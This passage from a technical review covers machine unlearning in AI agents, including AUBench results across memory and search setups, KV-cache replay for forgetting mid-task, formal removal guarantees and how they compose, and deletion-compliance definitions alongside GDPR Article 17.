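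### Three methods in four kinds of agent

SBU covers weights and memory but not tools. Lin and colleagues include all three in AUBench, an agent benchmark built from TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used gradient difference, KL minimisation and NPO to make Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B forget ten of these authors. Each unlearned model then answered questions alone, with a memory, with a search tool, and with both. The memory system, Mem0, added relevant records to the prompt. The search tool retrieved profiles from a fixed local collection of author profiles.

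Each cell gives the average token F1 on 200 questions about forgotten authors, then on 3,800 questions about retained ones. Before unlearning, the models alone scored 49.8 and 50.2 (Llama) and 43.6 and 43.4 (Qwen).

| Model and method | Alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient difference | 43.5 / 48.7 | 44.7 / 69.7 | 16.4 / 24.8 | 18.8 / 26.1 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 / 50.4 | 45.9 / 71.2 | 16.9 / 24.8 | 19.1 / 28.5 |
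| Llama, NPO | 27.0 / 34.4 | 32.1 / 46.9 | 14.5 / 15.2 | 15.8 / 23.3 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimisation on Qwen had the lowest forget score when the model answered alone (16.8) and the highest in the complete agent (36.9). Anyone choosing a method by its model-only score would have picked the one that revealed the most in the agent. These results support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting in a model doesn't reliably predict forgetting in the agent built on it.

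### Whether memory restored the facts

Lin and colleagues also conclude that memory restored access to the forgotten facts, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the memory ever contained them. According to the overview diagram, the memory and the search collection never contained the forgotten authors. According to the dataset description, the search collection held 200 author records and 4,000 facts, which covers everyone in TOFU, and the same facts went into the weights, the memory and the documents.

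The scores fit the diagram better. Averaged over the six unlearned models, memory raised the retain score by 21.9 points and the forget score by only 4.0. The two gains should have been closer if the memory had held both groups of authors, unless unlearning had also taught the models to ignore what the memory contained about the forgotten ones. One example fits the account in which the memory held both groups. After NPO, Qwen's answer left out that the author Raven Marais's mother was a zoologist, but its answer with memory included this.

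If the diagram is right, the rise from 16.8 to 30.1 needs another explanation. KL minimisation had badly damaged Qwen's answers about everyone, lowering its score for retained authors from 43.4 to 19.1. Records about other authors may have shown the model what a normal answer looks like, which would raise word overlap even when the facts were wrong. The prompt might also have helped the model express facts still in its weights.

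The further rise to 36.9 in the complete agent can't come from searching, because this agent searched on only 0.5% of the forget questions. The change in prompt and format that came with the search tool may have been enough to cause it. The experiment doesn't include an original model with memory or tools, and the paper doesn't report scores for an agent never exposed to the forgotten authors, though it names such an agent as part of the benchmark. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell how much of the 36.9 is recovered information.

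### Why search lowered the scores

Giving agents a search tool lowered every score in the table, for both forgotten and retained authors. On average, the forget score fell from 29.7 to 12.9 and the retain score from 34.9 to 17.3. Search should help an agent do better on authors it is allowed to discuss, so the drop mostly indicates that the agents couldn't use the tool.

Empty answers, which score zero, explain only part of it. With search alone, Qwen returned nothing for 58% of the forget questions after gradient difference and for 24.5% after KL minimisation. The answers that Qwen did give after gradient difference still averaged only about 10. Llama almost never returned an empty answer. After gradient difference or KL minimisation, it searched on 96% of the forget questions and still scored below 17. Qwen answered one question about Raven Marais with a reply about Simon Makoni, a different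 author.

Lin and colleagues suggest that unlearning leaves the model with false beliefs that conflict with the search results. A search tool that often returns the wrong page, or pages the model can't read properly, would produce the same scores. Among the complete Qwen agents, those that searched less scored higher on retained authors. The scores were 63.0 after KL minimisation (searching on 0.1% of questions), 52.8 after NPO (11.7%) and 45.3 after gradient difference (21.6%). KL minimisation's high forget score in the complete agent may come partly from the agent rarely using a faulty tool.

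AUBench's retain scores fell, but Chen and colleagues found the opposite effect in the experiments that led to Agentic Tool Unlearning. With Qwen3-8B after NPO, tools raised the score from 45.1 to 80.7 on related facts that the model was supposed to keep. The tools in Chen's experiments did contain the answers, and the agents could use them.

To unlearn the famous people in RWKU, Chen and colleagues trained only small LoRA additions, while Lin and colleagues describe training all the weights, which could have done more harm to the models' ability to call a tool and read its results.

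The scoring widened the difference. Chen and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, which ignores extra words, while token F1 penalises them. If the correct answer has five words and an agent copies a 30-word passage containing all five in order, ROUGE-L recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.29. The same answer therefore looks like a serious leak under ROUGE-L recall and mostly wrong under token F1. AUBench's low scores with search are therefore not evidence that search tools are safe.

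### Forgetting in the middle of a task

AUBench and SBU treat an agent's memory as a set of records that the operator can edit. Partway through a task, an agent also holds information in its current prompt and in its *key–value cache* (KV cache), which stores the model's intermediate calculations for each token it has read. The cache saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation at every turn. Yao and colleagues use the term *execution-state unlearning* for removing a fact from all of these places.

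The simplest repair is to cut the secret's own tokens out of the cache, but on three sets of tasks the agent still revealed the secret in 13%, 63% and 93% of cases. The model had computed the cache entries for later tokens using attention to the secret, so those entries carried traces of it. The cut also made the agent's tool calls less like those of an agent that had never seen the secret, with a difference score of 0.47, compared with 0.38 when nothing was removed. Removing everything derived from the secret stopped the leaks but left a difference of 0.23, because the agent then lacked summaries and plans that it should still have had.

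Replaying the session without the secret avoids both problems. With $R_t$ for the agent's full state after step $t$, $o_t$ for the new input at that step and $w$ for the model's weights, each step has the form

$$R_t = F(R_{t-1}, o_t; w)$$

If the secret arrived at step $\tau$, it did not affect any state up to $R_{\tau-1}$, so the software only has to cut the cache back to that point before the replay. It also restores the tools' environment from a snapshot and simulates actions with outside effects instead of repeating them, so the agent doesn't send the same email twice. In 450 runs with the same random seeds, the replayed agent's output matched a fully restarted agent's token for token.

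Telling the agent to forget was much less effective than replay. It seemed to work completely on one set of tasks, but the test question there never called for the secret. When Yao and colleagues tried six prompts, at least one extracted the secret in every case. Often it was enough to ask the agent what it had been told to forget. Replay leaked nothing under any of the six prompts. Replay also suits cases where the user never saw the information, such as hidden instructions on a web page that a security tool flags only after the agent has read them.

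Replay keeps the weights $w$ fixed, so its result matches an agent with the same model that never received the message. If the model learned Skerrow from the photograph, the replayed agent can still name the town and save it. The states before step $\tau$ may already contain the town's name if the model brought it up earlier in the session without being told.

Replay loses most of its advantage over a full restart if the operator also unlearns the weights. The new model can't reuse the cached entries because the old model calculated them. The old model may also have mentioned Skerrow in summaries it wrote before the message arrived. The software would have to run the whole session again, starting from a memory that no longer contains the town.

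## What a forgetting guarantee covers in a system of several parts

When a provider says its agent has forgotten where Ruth Pellow lives, it could mean that the model now behaves exactly like one retrained without that information, or only that the agent didn't name Skerrow during a test. Researchers have precisely defined both claims and others in between. The strongest claims cover only the model, not the rest of the system that users interact with.

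### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

*Exact unlearning* requires the unlearned model to have the same distribution as a model retrained on only the retained data, $U(A(D), D_f) \sim A(D_r)$. No test of the model can then determine better than chance whether the developer removed the data or never used it.

*Certified removal* allows a small difference with a proven limit. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it for a single training record $x$. For every set $T$ of possible models,

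$$P\big(U(A(D),x)\in T\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. The number $\epsilon$ limits their ratio, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Retraining gives zero for both. Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.0001, and a retrained model would answer a certain question with "Skerrow" 2% of the time. After certified removal, the model would give that answer at most 5.4% of the time.

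An unlearning method can leave evidence of a deleted record even when it brings the weights close to their retrained values. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight stays at exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If unlearning shrinks that weight to 0.001, anyone who inspects it can still tell that the record was there. Certified removal therefore uses random noise to hide what remains.

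*Bounded recovery* drops the comparison with a retrained model and limits how much of the target anyone can get out of an agent. This is the definition that Lin and colleagues give in AUBench. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the agent before unlearning and $\mathcal{A}^-$ for the agent afterwards, they require

$$\sup_{c,\,\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[S_f(\tau_{\mathcal{A}^-}(x;c,\alpha))\big] \le \epsilon_f$$

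$$\mathrm{Util}_r(\mathcal{A})-\mathrm{Util}_r(\mathcal{A}^-) \le \epsilon_r$$

For each question $x$ about the target, $\tau$ is the full record of the run, including search results and memory updates, and $S_f$ scores how much of the target appears in that record. The supremum (sup) is the highest average score over every setup $c$, such as with or without memory, and every permitted way $\alpha$ of questioning the agent. The other inequality limits how much usefulness the agent loses on everything else.

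All of this applies within a declared access boundary, a statement of which sources the agent may reach. If the boundary excludes the live web, the claim still holds when an agent finds Ruth Pellow's town in the newspaper. A provider can therefore make the claim easier to meet by including fewer sources in the boundary, so the claim means little unless the provider publishes the boundary with it.

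A fixed threshold also suits some targets better than others. On medical exam questions, even an agent that was never exposed to the target would fail a 5% threshold. The supremum covers every permitted strategy, so an experiment that tries only a few can disprove the claim but can't prove it. Lin and colleagues say that their scores don't provide a formal privacy guarantee.

*No measured gap* is the weakest claim. It means that AfterDeleteBench's recovery gap between the agent and its never-exposed twin is zero ($\Delta = 0$) on a finite set of questions. If neither agent reveals anything in 200 independent trials, the exposed agent's true rate of revealing something could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound applies only to questions like those in the test.

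A model that meets a stronger claim doesn't always meet a weaker one. A model retrained without the photograph meets the first claim, but if it learned the town from the newsletter, it can still exceed the recovery threshold.

### A guarantee for the model alone

Suppose that a model has a certificate with given values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The same values cover anything that software later computes from the model, such as its replies or a compressed copy of it, provided that nothing else in the computation depends on the target. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights after removal, $\theta^*$ the retrained weights, and $m$ everything else the agent uses. If $m$ would be the same in an agent never exposed to the target, then for any program $g$ and any set of outcomes $S$,

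$$P\big(g(\hat\theta,m)\in S\big)\le e^{\epsilon}P\big(g(\theta^*,m)\in S\big)+\delta$$

The evening summary about Ruth Pellow breaks this condition. The never-exposed agent wouldn't have that summary, so its memory is a different $m^*$, and the certificate doesn't relate $g(\hat\theta,m)$ to $g(\theta^*,m^*)$. If the agent reads the summary and always answers "Skerrow", while the never-exposed agent guesses the town 2% of the time, the two probabilities differ by a factor of 50. With $\delta$ at zero, a guarantee for the whole agent would need an $\epsilon$ of at least 3.9, even if the developer had retrained the model and the model's own $\epsilon$ was zero.

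Backflow can hide this dependence. If the old model recorded the town in memory before the removal, that memory depends on the photograph, even though no user ever mentioned Skerrow.

### When the epsilons and deltas add

An operator could instead obtain a separate guarantee for each part. Suppose that part $i$, after removal, is within $(\epsilon_i,\delta_i)$ of the same part in a never-exposed agent. The whole agent is then within

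$$\left(\sum_i \epsilon_i,\;\sum_i \delta_i\right)$$

of the never-exposed one if three conditions hold:

1. Every guarantee uses the same never-exposed agent as its reference.
2. Each part's guarantee holds for any fixed contents of the parts it draws on, and the parts otherwise make their random choices independently.
3. Everything else that affects the answers is the same in both agents.

For example, if the weights, memory and document index each have an $\epsilon$ of 0.5, the total is 1.5, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 4.5. An answer that an agent never exposed to the data gives 2% of the time could come up about 9% of the time. If the operator can delete exactly from the memory and the index, only the weights contribute, and the total is 0.5.

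Guo and colleagues prove a removal guarantee for a system with two parts, a network that extracts features from images and a linear classifier that uses those features. The network is trained with *differential privacy*, which adds noise so that no single record can change the result much, and the classifier supports certified removal. The $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ of the two parts add up to those of the whole system, even though the classifier depends on the network, because the classifier's guarantee holds for whatever features it receives.

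On photographs of house numbers, with a total $\epsilon$ of about 0.1, the two-part model was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% when the whole network was trained with differential privacy. Removing data from the classifier took 0.27 seconds, while retraining the whole network took more than an hour and a half.

An agent is much less orderly because its model writes to its memory, and if the system trains on conversations every night, the memory also feeds back into the model. Each exchange would need its own guarantee, and the totals would grow with every round.

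### Three leaky routes and a split code

Recovery rates don't combine in the same way as epsilons. Suppose that a questioner has a 0.1 chance of getting Ruth Pellow's town through the weights, 0.2 through the memory and 0.3 through the document index. If the three attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.1)(1-0.2)(1-0.3)=1-0.504=0.496$$

If three independent routes to the forgotten information work with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the chance that at least one works is 0.496. Reporting only the worst single route would give 0.3. If the routes are not independent, the chance can be as low as 0.3, when the weaker routes work only if the strongest one does, or as high as 0.6, when no two routes ever work together. AUBench's definition takes the supremum over set-ups. With independent routes, this is at least 0.496 if one set-up lets the questioner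 try all three, but only 0.3 if every set-up has a single route.

An operator who doesn't know how much the three routes overlap can still keep the total below 5% by keeping each route below about 1.7%. This works when each route reveals either all or none of a fact, but it fails when different routes reveal different parts of it.

In the invented code NORTH-HERON-47, the region is stored in the weights, the word in the memory and the number in a document. If there are eight possible regions, 1,000 words and 100 numbers, someone who has only the word, the most revealing piece, must guess among 800 codes and has a 0.00125 chance of being right. The chances of guessing the code from each piece alone add up to about 0.0014, but an agent that has all three can write it out every time. The models in AfterDeleteBench often joined such pieces when all of them were in memory.

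Parts that each pass an exact test can even fail it when combined. Suppose the code is 4719, the memory holds the random number 8305, and the index holds the last four digits of their sum, 3024. Whatever the code is, either number alone is equally likely to be anything from 0000 to 9999. If a never-exposed agent would hold unrelated random numbers in the same places, each part has an $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ of zero. Yet subtracting the memory's number from the index's, modulo 10,000, recovers the code. Adding up the parts' $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ values doesn't bound the leakage from the whole system because the two parts share a random choice, which breaks the second condition.

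A tester therefore has to try combinations of routes as well as single ones. Counting the single routes, three routes have seven combinations and four have 15. Testing only the complete agent can miss leaks, because an extra tool can keep a model from revealing something it would otherwise reveal, as seems to have happened in AUBench.

### Why certified removal doesn't reach large multimodal models

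The certificates that Guo and colleagues prove are for linear models with a convex loss, which means that training has a single best solution. Their method has three steps:

1. During training, the developer adds a random term to the loss, so that the final weights carry some noise.
2. When a request arrives, the software estimates how the best weights would move without the record $x$ and shifts them by that amount:
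$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$
Here $w^*$ is the trained weights, $\Delta$ is the record's contribution to the gradient, and $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how the remaining loss curves in every pair of directions.
3. The software calculates a limit on the error in this estimate and adds it to a running total. When the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer retrains.

On photographs of scenes such as bedrooms, this allowed more than 10,000 removals before retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took less than 1/250 of the computation needed for retraining.

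Almost none of this applies to a model such as LLaVA. Its loss isn't convex, so different training runs end at different solutions, and Guo and colleagues say that their method doesn't support such losses. Even the single matrix that LLaVA first used as its connecting layer doesn't qualify, because its output passes through the whole language model before reaching the loss. The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. The noise also has to be present from the start of training, so a developer can't add the certificate to an existing model.

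In the experiment on scenes, the certificate covers only the final linear classifier. The features came from a network trained on a billion Instagram images, and Guo and colleagues treated those images as public data that would never need removal. The vision encoder plays the same role in a multimodal model, and it is one of the places where Ruth Pellow's photograph may have left traces.

Differential privacy could cover the whole network, since a model that hardly depends on any one record needs no change when someone removes that record. But most differentially private models lose a good deal of accuracy, and the protection weakens when the same information appears in several records. If a guarantee has an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 for one record and the town appears in 20 records, the $\epsilon$ for all of them is 10, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of about 22,000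 with and without those records.

A certificate also requires a list of the records to remove, which the person making the request seldom has. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) addresses the earlier question of which facts about a person a model has learned. Its method checks, across many wordings, whether the model assigns a higher probability to a true statement about someone than to the same statement with other values. Tests of 15 models on 200 people found that larger models had learned more, and that models had learned more about people with a larger web presence. The method can show Ruth Pellow that a model links her to Skerrow, but not which training documents the link came from.

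### Judging the whole data collector

*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion so that it covers everything a company stores and sends. The definition has three parties. The data collector $X$ is the company with all its software, the requester $Y$ sends the company data and later asks for deletion, and the environment $Z$ is everyone else.

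The definition compares two histories. In the real one, $Y$ sends the data and then has it deleted. In the ideal one, $Y$ never contacts the company. The company is *deletion-compliant* if nobody can tell the histories apart from the company's final memory and from everything $Z$ has seen. For every test $D$ that outputs 0 or 1,

$$\Big|P\big[D(\mathrm{state}_X^{\text{real}},\mathrm{view}_Z^{\text{real}})=1\big]-P\big[D(\mathrm{state}_X^{\text{ideal}},\mathrm{view}_Z^{\text{ideal}})=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

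where $\varepsilon$ has to be negligibly small.

This is the never-exposed reference for a whole organisation, and it covers much that a test of the model would miss. The company must delete derived records, so it needs to track where it uses each person's data. Its storage layout matters too, because a gap between two files can show that a third was once there and how large it was. Garg and colleagues recommend *history-independent* data structures, whose arrangement in memory depends only on their current contents.

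The definition includes what $Z$ has seen, so the company can't show the data to anyone else, even before a deletion request. Garg and colleagues offer a conditional version for a company that passes data to another company, such as a cloud provider, if the second company also deletes on request.

Under the definition, the company isn't responsible for links it couldn't know about. For example, a service might give a user a pseudonym computed from her real name, and she might then open another account under that pseudonym. If she deletes only the original account, information about her name survives in the other. The definition excludes such cases by requiring that $Y$ send nothing to $Z$ and delete everything it sent to the company.

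### Too strict, then too lenient

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that a single leaked bit violates the definition. A social network or messaging service could never comply, since its purpose is to show people one another's data. They propose a weaker rule: someone who knows everything $Z$ has seen must be able to reproduce the company's final memory. The company then keeps nothing about the requester that the outside world doesn't already have. This rule also extends more easily to several systems, because systems that comply separately also comply when they run side by side.

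Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* that this rule is too lenient. Under it, a public noticeboard that records who has read each post could keep a deleted post forever, as long as one person had read it. Their alternative, *deletion-as-control*, lets the company use the data freely until the user requests deletion. Afterwards, the company's memory must be one that could plausibly have arisen from the other users' messages alone. If Bob copied Alice's post into his own, Bob's copy stays after Alice's request.

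Suppose a neighbour tells an agent where Ruth Pellow lives, and the agent emails her address to a florist. If the neighbour then deletes the conversation, the florist has no duty to delete the address.

| Definition | The agent's own records of the address | The florist's reply, which repeats the address |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Deleting them isn't enough, because the email already broke the rule | Also breaks the rule |
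| Godin and Lamontagne | The agent may keep them, because the florist has the address | May stay |
| Cohen and colleagues | The agent must delete them | May stay |

Deletion-as-control is probably the closest to what the neighbour would expect, but it doesn't give agents a general rule for combining guarantees. Cohen and colleagues prove a rule for one narrow case, in which two systems receive the same requests, never exchange anything, and reply only to whoever contacted them. The first system can have any $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, but the second must have zero for both and always give the same replies to the same requests. The pair then has the first system's $\epsilon$ and $\delta$. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent's model and memory because they exchange text.

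These definitions also protect the person who supplied the data, here the neighbour. Godin and Lamontagne say that their work and that of Garg and colleagues leave out data that someone else uploaded. Ruth Pellow sent the agent nothing, so none of the three definitions gives her a way to have her address deleted.

### Copies and tools outside the provider's control

Any formal guarantee about an agent has to treat the outside world as given. The never-exposed agent can read the same newspaper website as the real agent, so the real agent can match it perfectly while both answer "Skerrow". The provider can restrict its own search tool, but it can't promise that a search tool a customer adds later will follow the same rule, or that no user will put the fact back in the prompt, as *UnUnlearning* argues.

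The provider also cannot delete copies that have already left the system. If a developer published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded the old version still has it, and certified removal covers only the new version. Likewise, the florist still has the email. The provider can pass on the deletion request, but its guarantee then depends on whether the recipients comply.

Even for data on its own machines, a provider generally can't prove to an outsider that it has deleted the data. Garg and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could keep a secret copy, except in special settings, such as when its storage has a known limit. An honest company can use all three definitions to check whether its procedures work, but a user who doubts the company's honesty would need an audit or a regulator.

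### What the law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, requires a company to erase someone's personal data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies. For example, the company may no longer need the data, or the person may have withdrawn consent, leaving no other legal basis. The article also lists five groups of exceptions, including freedom of expression, legal claims, and some archiving and research. The right belongs to the person the data is about, whoever supplied it, so Ruth Pellow can invoke it even where the formal definitions leave her out.

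If a company has made the data public, the article requires it to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased. The company does not have to retrieve every copy.

Regulators enforce the article. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026), in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, count 205 violations in the regulation's first five years. In one of their examples, Clearview AI built a face-recognition system from billions of photographs without labelling who was in them, so it couldn't find every picture of a person who asked for erasure. Several regulators fined the company in 2022.

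European regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. According to Staufer, the Hamburg and Danish authorities argued that language models learn statistical relations between tokens and don't store personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the regulation's application consistent across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), by contrast, rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and leaves national authorities to decide case by case.

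A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood that queries would produce such data, whether or not the user was looking for it. The assessment must consider every means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. This test resembles bounded recovery more than exact unlearning, since it concerns how much personal data comes out and doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. The opinion sets no numerical threshold.

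The EDPB considers that the regulation wouldn't apply to running a model if its developer trained it unlawfully on personal data but then made it truly anonymous. The regulation would still apply to personal data that a company collects while people use the model. An agent's memory is largely such data, so the duty to erase can cover the neighbour's stored conversations even when it doesn't cover the weights.
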